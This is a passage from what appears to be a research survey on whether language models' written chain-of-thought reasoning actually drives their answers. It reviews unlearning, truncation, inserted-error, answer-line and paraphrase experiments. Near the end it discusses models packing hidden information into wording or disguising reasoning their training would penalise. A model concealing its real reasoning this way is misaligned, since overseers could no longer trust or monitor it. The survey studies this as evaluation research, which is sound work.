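3. Check that the model still gives the same answers to 20 other questions and still does well on a general test.
4. Ask the original question again, without written reasoning, and see whether the answer has changed.

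They repeated this for each sentence separately, and counted the reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer. Across four models and four sets of questions, this happened for 22% to 71% of the texts. For comparison, they planted a mistake in the written reasoning instead. Unlearning changed more answers than planted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama-3-8B on a set of school science questions, for instance, unlearning changed 40% of the answers and planted mistakes changed 16%.

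Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that editing the text underestimates faithfulness. It might, but the two methods measure different links. The unlearning test compares two answers that the model gives to the same question without written reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava make explicit in their definition. A positive result suggests that the model answers directly using the same knowledge it expresses in its written reasoning. That is evidence of faithfulness, but even a model like Idle, whose text has no effect on its answers, could do well on the test.

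The method also depends on how precisely it can remove a fact. On average, unlearning one sentence changed between 0.5% and 5% of the answers to other questions. If the figure is 4% and the reasoning has five sentences, side effects alone could change the answer in up to 20% of cases. If one of the sentences states the answer, making that sentence less probable may also directly make the answer less probable, even if the model used nothing else in the reasoning.

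## Cutting the reasoning short: does an early answer show that the rest was idle?

The simplest way to intervene on a model's written reasoning is to delete the end of it. Everything that remains is the model's own text, so nobody has to write a convincing error or find every copy of a number. This is early answering, and several later studies build on the version that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023:

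1. Have the model reason about a multiple-choice question and answer it.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Keep none of the sentences, then only the first, then the first two, and so on up to the complete text.
4. Each time, ask the model for its single most likely answer.
5. Record how often that answer matches the one it gives after the complete text.

The match rate, plotted against the share of the reasoning kept, forms a curve that reaches 100% when nothing is cut. The score is the area above this curve. Suppose a model writes four sentences per question, and its answers match 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time with zero to four of them kept. Straight lines between those points leave an area of 0.35 above them. A score of 0 means that no cut changed any answer. The score is higher when cuts change more answers, or when answers keep changing until late in the text. Because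 texts vary in length, the researchers calculated a score for each length and averaged them, giving more weight to the more common lengths. They read a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

### Dependence without a gain in accuracy

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to be a helpful assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, the model wrote 100 pieces of reasoning, averaging about four sentences each. The table shows five of the tasks.

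| Task | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning | Change in points | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | +15.3 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | +1.0 | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | +3.8 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | +0.8 | 0.02 |

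The answer after complete reasoning differed from the direct answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science tasks.

As with LogiQA, the change in accuracy on HellaSwag and MMLU is a poor guide to how much the model's answers depend on its reasoning. The two tasks have the same dependence score, although reasoning made the model worse at HellaSwag and better at MMLU.

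A high score is evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning controls the answer. On LogiQA the model was wrong more often than right, so it may have had no strong preference between options, and almost any change to the text might have changed its answer. The reasoning also nearly always ends by stating the answer, so cutting off the end removes a line the model could have copied. On AQuA, the early answers seldom matched the answer given after the full reasoning until the last two sentences were included. The model could have finished its calculation in those sentences or copied its answer from them. Copying can't be the full explanation, because the model did so badly on AQuA without reasoning that it must usually have derived the stated answer from the earlier steps.

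### How much text follows the last change

Reasoning models write much of their text after a forced answer has stopped changing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The tasks included answering multiple-choice and numerical questions, writing search queries and choosing tools. The answer changed at some point on only 32% of the questions, and after the last change the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average. Results varied widely between tasks, and the choice of tool almost never changed.

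*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts reasoning tokens as surplus from the first point where the trial answer matches the final one. By that measure, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens were surplus in five models. But a model can reach its final answer, abandon it and come back. Datta and colleagues found about three brief departures of this kind per text on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They filter these out as noise before looking for lasting changes. Some surely are noise, but others may be slips that the model corrected a sentence or two later. In those cases, the later text affected the answer by restoring it.

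*Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes temporal faithfulness, which concerns whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, from causal faithfulness, which concerns whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. Early answering measures timing, and whether it also reveals causes depends on what the remaining text would have done if the answer had been different or wrong.

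### Easy recall and hard science

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to predict a model's final answer from unfinished reasoning. It tests DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

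The first method was a probe that read the model's activations. A probe limited to one token at a time did little better than guessing, at 32%, but one that combined activations from the whole text so far reached 88% on DeepSeek-R1. The second method forced the model to give an answer. The third used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text. It was instructed to infer which option the text was leading to, without solving the question, and to give no prediction if this was unclear.

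On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text reader became accurate only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's, so a figure near zero means that they improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two figures were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

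Reasoning is called performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident of the model's answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's reading.

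This gap is between the answer a model could give and what its text has disclosed so far. It is good evidence that the text reports the model's leaning late, but a late report can still affect the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% while the model was following the rules of Python 2. At the 38th step the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe moved to another answer. An experimenter who had stopped the model a few steps earlier would have recorded a confident answer and might have called the remaining steps performative.

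Written reconsiderations like that one were about half as common, per step, in texts where the probe stayed above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that reconsiderations reflect real uncertainty. It is unclear whether they also change the answer. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe, while GPT-OSS-120B's tended to precede them. This pattern varied with the dataset and with how many steps the researchers allowed between a reconsideration and a shift.

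The same experiments give a reason to be cautious about forced answers. In two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse predictors in the second half of the reasoning, even as the probes improved. The researchers suggest that a sudden stop makes the model produce something plausible from an unfinished calculation. If so, a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have reached, and forced answers may change even when the model's conclusion hasn't.

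### Locating the commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They forced an answer after each sentence by closing the reasoning and adding "Therefore, the final answer is". They then recorded a confidence *p*, based on the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest one-step rise:

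*i*\* = the sentence *i* for which *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁ is largest

If a model's confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.75. Real texts often had one rise much larger than the others. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

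The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Google's Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. From the boundary onwards, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning. In many texts, the model had some confidence in a different answer before the boundary but later abandoned it.

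To test the two sides, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. They raised or lowered a fixed share of the numbers by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answers that survived edits before the boundary | Answers that survived edits after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

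They conclude that the text after the boundary is epiphenomenal, with little or no influence on the final answer.

### Whether the later text is epiphenomenal

The label is too strong if it means that the later text, like the barometer's needle, has no causal effect. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, even though the working that led to the answer was left intact. The later text can therefore change the answer, at least when it contains many errors.

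The edits were also a weak test of how much influence the later text has. Suppose that text states the final answer three times. Altering 20% of the numbers at random changes all three copies in only 0.8% of texts, and altering 50% does so in 12.5%. In the rest, at least one correct copy survives, along with the working before the boundary. In Kang and colleagues' additions, a surviving copy made a large difference, since the model usually ignored a change to one copy of a number but always followed a change to both.

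The table's two columns also differ in how much of the reasoning the model was given. It was given the complete reasoning for edits after the boundary, but for edits before it, the researchers removed everything that came later, so the model could not use a second statement of the result or detect the error. Some of the difference between 61% and 95% may come from the missing text rather than from the greater importance of the earlier text. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier numbers and either leave the later ones in place or let the model write a new ending.

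The choice of texts also matters. Scalena and colleagues dropped every text where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In the remaining texts, something before the boundary made a difference, because the model did badly without reasoning. But this filter also guaranteed that confidence would rise substantially somewhere, though not necessarily in a single sentence. It may also explain an apparent disagreement with *Reasoning Theater*. Scalena and colleagues report that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, but they had removed the questions that were easy enough to answer directly, where difficulty should matter most.

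The most important gap concerns standby checks, which affect the answer only if they find an error. In every text used in the corruption test, the model already gave its final answer at the boundary, so a later check had nothing to correct. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say the forcing phrase itself pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the later text is useless.

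*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for idleness. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct answer inside nine models and picked out steps where the text had not yet reached the model's answer and this probability barely moved. Across 314 texts, the model's answer never changed during such a step. That is close to true by definition, because they had chosen the steps for being stable. In a more independent test, they replaced the text at these steps with text from elsewhere. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more.

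That is good evidence that many sentences contribute almost nothing in ordinary runs. But the researchers did not change the earlier text in these runs, so a check that found no error could be replaced without loss.

### Stopping and continuing from the same point

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates two quantities that early answering tends to conflate. The commitment, π, is the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops now, and the verdict, Φ, is the probability that it will be correct if the model continues. The value of continuing is Φ − π. Two unfinished texts might both have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer, while a forced answer would be right 75% of the time for the first and 25% for the second. Continuing would then lower the chance of a correct answer for the first text and raise it for the second.

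They measured both quantities in a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. At regular intervals, they copied the unfinished text and forced an answer from it. They found 379 points where a forced answer was first correct, and had the model continue from each one four times. For 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. This supports the claim that further reasoning rarely changes a model's answer once it is correct.

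They then inserted a remark at 90 of these points, beginning "Wait, I made an error earlier" and followed by a wrong answer. This was usually a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem, or a whole number next to the correct one.

| | Correct if the model stops | Correct if the model continues |
|---|---|---|
| No remark inserted | 100% | 94.4% |
| Wrong answer inserted | 32.2% | 93.6% |

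The 100% figure was guaranteed because the researchers chose points where the forced answer was correct. After the remark, 64.4% of the forced answers repeated the wrong answer it contained. When the model could continue reasoning, it ended with that answer only 5% of the time.

An experiment that only cuts ordinary reasoning short would produce just the top row, where continuing appears to be useless or slightly harmful. In the bottom row, continuing raises accuracy by about 61 points. The model and the position in the reasoning are the same in both rows, so finding that later text adds nothing in an ordinary run doesn't show that it could add nothing. The later text in Zhou and colleagues' experiment functions very like a standby check.

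It is uncertain how far this result extends, because the model was small and the problems were all mathematical. The inserted error was also easy to repair, because no working supported it and the model's correct working was still intact above it. An error in the working itself might be harder to correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found about 19 local checks per text, where a model questions a step and revises it within the next few, and the corrections were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced. Checks of a whole solution were rarer, at about six per text, and according to earlier work that the paper cites, most of them restate the original answer whether or not it is correct. Late checks are mainly checks of a whole solution, so we should not assume that they would catch a serious mistake.

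### The experiment that truncation leaves out

If a model has to stop reasoning early and still gives the answer it would give after its full reasoning, the text up to the cut is enough for that answer. A company that wants to save tokens needs to know only this. But the result doesn't show that the model used the text before the cut, or that the text after the cut could not have changed the answer. A model like Backup would probably have an early-answering score close to zero, even though replacement text can usually change its answer.

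Replacing the earlier text would show whether the model uses it. To find out whether a later step matters, an experimenter has to test it both when the earlier text is right and when it is wrong. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score around this idea. For each step, they measured how much the probability of the original answer fell when they altered the numbers in that step. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

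score = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

A check that does nothing in a correct solution but restores the correct answer in a damaged one might have effects of 0 and 0.7, which average to a score of 0.35, and truncation would have missed it. Zhao and colleagues show one case where a model follows a correct self-check and recovers its answer after such damage, and another where the model ignores the check and answers wrongly.

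Even by this more generous measure, many steps had almost no effect. On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by the very large Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in the model tested. So a substantial part of the reasoning seems idle, and not only because nothing happened to go wrong.

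However, the checks in this experiment were left over from correct solutions. The score measures whether a model follows a check that is already on the page, and not whether it would have written a useful one after making a mistake. A more decisive experiment would combine this design with the one from Zhou and colleagues:

1. Find the commitment boundary in a text.
2. Insert an error before it, ideally one that the same model made in another run, and carry it through to the boundary so that the text implies a wrong answer.
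3. In some runs, force an answer at the boundary. In others, let the model continue freely.
4. In a third group, add the same amount of text on an unrelated subject before asking for the answer.
5. Repeat all three without the error.

If the model corrects a wrong answer more often when it continues freely than in either of the other groups, the text after the boundary can change the answer, and the extra computation alone does not explain the effect. If the wrong answer remains equally often in all three groups, the later text has no causal effect on errors of that kind.

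## Inserting errors: what a changed or unchanged answer shows

If a model's answer comes from its written reasoning, a wrong number in the reasoning should lead to a wrong answer. Researchers have planted errors in three ways, which leave the model different amounts of room to react:

- Continuation: alter one step, delete everything after it, and let the model write the rest before it answers.
- Forced answer: alter one step, delete everything after it, and make the model answer at once.
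- Finished text: alter a complete piece of reasoning and have the model answer from it.

### The mistake test of 2023

Lanham and colleagues used continuation, with the same model and eight tasks as in their early-answering test. A second language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The score is again the area above a curve, which here plots how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the mistake. The score was 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA and 0.07 on ARC Easy. All eight tasks scored higher than in the early-answering test, and their ranking was almost the same.

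In one question, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. With 20% in place of 24% in the altered text, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often picks the closest option in such cases, although here 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

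The model's working followed the error exactly, but the model could not give the answer the error implied. The score counts this case the same as one in which the mistake merely confused the model and it picked an option at random. Unchanged answers are also hard to interpret, partly because the second model produced a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time or slightly more, so some altered sentences may have contained nothing to react to.

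### Six readings of one edit

Suppose the complete reasoning for the apples problem is "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." An experimenter changes the first result to 4 and, in the finished-text design, may also change the later lines to match. The model's answer then has at least six possible explanations.

| Answer | Explanation | What the model does | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignoring | Works out 9 from the question, as it would have done without the edit | Make every line support 10. The answer should still be 9. |
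| 9 | Repair | Reads the 4, recognises that it should be 3, and adds 6 to 3 | Force an answer at once. Some of the repairs should fail. |
| 9 | Second route | Normally adds 6 to the written number, but turns to the question when the two conflict | Hide the question. The answer should become 10. |
| 10 | Following | Adds 6 to the written 4 | Change the 4 to 5. The answer should become 11. |
| 10 | Copying | Repeats a last line that says "The answer is 10" | Delete that line. The answer should no longer be 10. |
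| 12 | Disruption | Becomes less reliable because the text is odd | Insert nonsense instead. It should do as much damage. |

The boundary between repair and a second route is not sharp. A reader can see that "23 − 20 = 4" is wrong without knowing the question. If the edit were "22 − 20 = 2", the arithmetic would be correct, and the reader would need the question to find the mistake.

The design of the experiment affects which explanations of the result are likely. Letting the model continue writing after the inserted error gives it the most room to correct the error, since it can write "wait, that should be 3". Forcing an answer removes that opportunity but may also interrupt a calculation. If the model is given finished reasoning, the main risk is that it copies the last line.

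### When the answer stays the same

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to distinguish ignored errors from repaired ones. They planted errors in reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, then let the model continue. They told another language model to label a continuation "self-correction" if it openly corrected the error and "silent bypass" if it reached the right answer without comment. Among the 15,336 continuations that kept the right answer, the share labelled "silent bypass" ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions.

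Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed 97% of the time, so readers can apply the defined categories consistently. But the categories describe the text, and if the text doesn't mention an error, the model may have ignored the error or corrected it without writing the correction. A model that recovers the correct answer may also have used the steps before the error, which were still in place, so the recovery does not establish Jia and Mu's claim that the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

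Their count of wrong answers is more reliable, since it did not vary with the judge's instructions. After an arithmetic error, Gemma gave a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K's school problems and 64.5% of the time on a harder set of multi-step sums. Gemma may have relied more on its written reasoning for the harder sums, or it may have been worse at spotting the errors in them.

Models sometimes correct an error without showing the correction in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started models' reasoning with a passage containing an error such as 3 + 4 = 6. Three models from DeepSeek's R1 family openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time on GSM8K. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the response after it gave the right one. In one example, the reasoning ended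 with $20 and the response gave $18.

Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had simply solved the problem again from the question. They hid the question, leaving only the flawed reasoning, and the pattern persisted. It also persisted on newly constructed problems, which the models could not have memorised. So at least some of the right answers probably came from the text that contained the error. An experimenter who recorded only the final answers might have concluded that this text did no causal work.

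Planted errors may be easier to correct than errors a model makes on its own. On GSM8K, the smallest of the three R1 models reached a wrong result in 17.5% of its unaltered reasoning, and its response corrected only about one in nine of these errors.

A model's activations can also indicate an error that the model doesn't correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect reasoning using a model's activations, and it scored 0.95 out of 1. Yet the models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 they gave to correct reasoning. Four attempts to use the internal signal to fix the errors failed. The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step, so it may partly have detected how hard the problem was rather than any particular mistake.

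A model's answer can also stay the same when its reasoning changes a great deal. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered single steps in the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that all nine could solve. Some edits added a false step or an invented mathematical fact. Others filled a step with random characters or replaced it with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, to test for general disruption. The models nearly always recovered, but their reasoning could grow by more than 200%. Such a large increase shows that they reacted to the edit, even though their answers stayed the same.

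### The answer line

Worked solutions in benchmarks such as GSM8K usually end with a line like "The answer is 24," so corrupting the end of a solution also corrupts that line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much this matters by removing the line and leaving the rest of the solution unchanged.

Garcia divided finished solutions into thirds, changed the numbers and operations in one third at a time, and asked Qwen 2.5-3B for the answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on 100 problems with the answer line and 300 problems without it.

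| Part altered | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

The model answered correctly 6% of the time from the question alone, so its accuracy depended on something in the text. When the text included the answer line, altering the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, and the earlier steps seemed not to matter. Without the answer line, the same alteration lowered accuracy by 4 points, and the middle third mattered most. An experimenter who tested only text with the answer line would have concluded that the important reasoning happens at the end.

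In a second experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately, on 300 problems for each combination.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the steps, which changed accuracy by at most 5 points. But that figure comes from the first column, where the model can copy a correct answer line, and this hides much of the steps' effect. In the second column, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%. When Garcia removed the answer line in another test, the model was right 58% of the time from the steps alone.

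Pairing correct steps with a wrong answer line is a good test of copying, and Garcia ran it on ten models. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the planted wrong answer 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98%, Qwen 2.5-7B 100% and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. Size was not the only influence, since the rate also varied among three models with about 14 billion parameters: 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for Phi-4 and 6% for Qwen 2.5-14B.

The 100% figure also depends on how Garcia counted. Qwen 2.5-7B often put a minus sign before the number, and only 30% of its answers matched the planted one exactly, although none were correct. On the problems Garcia used for the 32-billion-parameter model, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 59%. It fell to 2% when Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question. So these models seem much more likely to copy a stated answer at the end of the reasoning than one above the question.

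Even if a model copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning, the earlier steps can still affect the answer, because in an ordinary run the model has to produce that line itself. Garcia let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own reasoning on 200 problems and stopped it after each step. It was right 2% of the time after one step and 56% after finishing. When Garcia added a wrong answer line to the model's finished reasoning, the model gave that wrong answer 69% of the time. The model seems to work out the answer step by step as it writes, then copy the result from the last line.

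Garcia proposes three controls for any experiment that corrupts reasoning:

1. Test the model on the question alone, to make sure that it does significantly better with the reasoning.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Garcia also recommends repeating the experiment without the answer line. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) similarly separates the final answer from the reasoning to test language models that grade solutions. One set of solutions has intact reasoning but a wrong final answer, and another has the same wrong number wherever the answer appears.

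These controls account for copying but not for redundancy among the steps. Without an answer line, Qwen 2.5-32B was right on all 100 problems, and altering any one third of the steps lowered its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Given only the question, it was right 30% of the time. So it needed the text on most of the problems, but no single third of the text was essential.

Replacing the answer line can also cause disruption. When Garcia replaced it with a remark about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the right number with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems. Garcia then switched to a more neutral sentence, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the original line.

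Garcia presents the first experiment as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' protocol. But in that protocol's mistake test, the model writes everything after the error, including any statement of the answer, so no answer line written by the experimenters can mislead it. Garcia's criticism applies to tests that edit finished text.

### Edits with one correct consequence

Experimenters can more easily tell whether a model followed an edit to its reasoning or was merely disrupted by it if they know which answer the edit should produce. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking up to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. Qwen3-8B marked seven as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers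 changed one of those marks to false, kept the student's answer the same, and asked for the grade again. The model gave a 6, as the rule requires.

In another task, the model lists the values of a program's variables line by line, then states the output. One short program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the list should include *y* = 4, and the output is 8. If the researchers change *y* to 7 in the list, a model that relies on the list should answer 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably worked out the output from the program instead. An answer of 11 would show that the list affects the answer but does not fully determine it.

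Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four such tasks. They planted errors in lists that a model had got right and corrected lists it had got wrong. The table shows how often three models' answers matched the rule before and after these edits.

| Model | Grading, before | Grading, after | Program output, before | Program output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
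| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

On the programs, the largest model's answers agreed most often with its own lists and least often with the edited ones. Editing the marks affected the grades much more than editing the lists affected the program answers, probably because the model can run a short program directly but cannot easily find the grade without counting the marks.

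A low figure after an edit does not necessarily mean the model is at fault. The list with *y* = 7 contradicts the program above it, and a model that relies on the program gives the program's true output. Like Kang and colleagues' edits to one copy of a number, the test measures which source the model uses when two disagree.

A model might also try to follow the edited text but apply the rule wrongly. To remove that difficulty, Somov and colleagues had models pass the text to an external tool that applied the rule for them. The difference between consistency before the edits and consistency both before and after them then fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent failure came from difficulty applying the rule. This is plausible for the grades. But the tool also changes the task, because the model now only has to copy the edited text into a request,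 and the tool's answer follows automatically. On the programs, the tool prevents the model from taking the direct route, so the improvement does not show that the model's own answers depended on the list.

Models generally followed planted errors more often than corrections. But the corrections came from cases the model had already got wrong, which may have been harder.

### Confidence lost per corrupted step

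Even when an answer stays the same, the model may become less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this with forced answers. They corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it, and recorded the margin, which is how far the model's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best alternative. They scaled the margins so that different models are comparable, and calculated

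loss = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) ÷ |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. A loss above 100 means the model now scores a wrong answer above the right one, and a negative loss means the right answer's margin has grown. To limit general disruption, the researchers rejected corrupted steps that changed the length by more than two tokens or to which the model assigned too low a probability.

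The table gives the average loss for three models on GSM8K and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus." Accuracy with the original reasoning was 99% or 100% in all six cases.

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

The models therefore differed widely in how much they depended on the text, though they were almost equally accurate. Corrupting the text increased Gemma's margin for the right answer by about half. This was an increase in confidence, although one caption in the paper describes it as an improvement in accuracy, which was already 99%.

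Ye and colleagues interpret the negative result as a sign that Gemma's reasoning on these puzzles is a post-hoc rationalisation. But reasoning that has no effect on the answer should give a loss near zero, not a large negative one. If the original reasoning made Gemma less confident of the right answer, it had an effect, though an unhelpful one.

It is also unclear whether the planted error caused the increase. The researchers had deleted the later steps from the corrupted version, and Gemma may have been more confident without them. The wording could also have contributed. In the paper's example, the corruption changes "every" to "no", and the right answer to its sample puzzle is "False". An extra negative sentence might make a model more inclined to answer "False" whatever the sentence means.

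The deletion also makes small losses hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. If corrupting the fifth step has little effect, the model may not use that step, or the first four may already have been enough. They also report a "reasoning horizon", typically 70% to 85% of the way through the text, after which steps contribute little. On the logic puzzles, though, the horizon for two of the three models was the last step, so there were no later steps that contributed little.

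### Why a predicted change is stronger evidence

If a planted error confused a model so badly that it picked at random from 50 wrong numbers, it would give the number the error implies only 2% of the time. If that number appears in 80% of runs, confusion can't be the main explanation. On a true-or-false question, however, the answer can change only to the one the error implies, so we can't tell whether the model followed the error or was confused by it. This weakens the evidence from Somov and colleagues' fact-checking task, which had only two possible verdicts.

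Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a test in which the model was unlikely to reach the predicted answer by luck. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts of the form "The *r* of *X* is *Y*", using made-up names so that it could not know the answers from training. They asked the model to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at each step. They then replaced one of those names with another that also led to an answer under the listed facts, and let the model continue. It gave the predicted answer, the one the new name led to, in 88.2% of 873 cases.

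Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also left the text alone and replaced only the activations at the written name, which produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. Putting the same activations at a random position did so 11.3% of the time. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the model uses its stated steps. But when they replaced the activations at the relevant fact in the prompt, which the model certainly needed, they got the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The method evidently misses some real effects, so 76.9% may be an underestimate.

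If a model often gives the answer that follows from an inserted error, and the experimenter has ruled out copying from an answer line, this is good evidence that the content of the reasoning can control the answer. The evidence covers only the kinds of error the experimenter tried, and it doesn't show whether the model used its written reasoning to reach the answer it gave before the edit.

An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the reasoning has no effect, since the model may have corrected the error. The evidence is stronger if the experimenter makes the whole text support one wrong answer, leaves the model no room to write a correction, and varies the size and type of the error. If the model still gives its original answer every time, the content of the reasoning has no causal effect on the answer for that range of errors.

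## Paraphrase and filler text: is it the meaning that matters?

An answer can depend on the written reasoning without depending on what the sentences mean. The choice of words might carry information that a human reader would miss, or the tokens might help only because the network runs again for each one. Researchers can help separate these possibilities by paraphrasing the reasoning, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, or by replacing it with filler such as a row of dots, which removes the meaning but keeps the length.

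The table shows what should happen to four hypothetical models, each of which depends on only one thing.

| What the answer depends on | Delete the text | Replace it with filler | Reword it | Change what it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the text | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The added computation | Changes | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The wording | Changes | Changes | Changes | May stay the same |
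| The meaning | Changes | Changes | Same answer | Changes |

Rewording the reasoning doesn't change the answer in three of the four rows. A stable answer is therefore evidence against hidden information in the wording, but it can't show that the model uses the text's meaning, because a model that ignores its text would be just as stable. Filler text is informative only when compared with deleting the text. If the model does better with dots than with no text, something other than meaning has helped. A model like Backup would be harder to classify, since it can answer without the text even though the text's meaning can change its answer.

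### Rewording the opening

Lanham and colleagues had reason to suspect that the wording of the reasoning might carry information beyond its meaning. Training that rewards correct answers but also favours short ones might teach a model to pack information into its phrasing. A model might also learn to disguise reasoning that its training would penalise.

To test this, the researchers had a language model reword the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on. They hid the question from this model so that it would not steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning and answered. The researchers did not reword the whole text, because the original model could then have copied the answer stated near the end.

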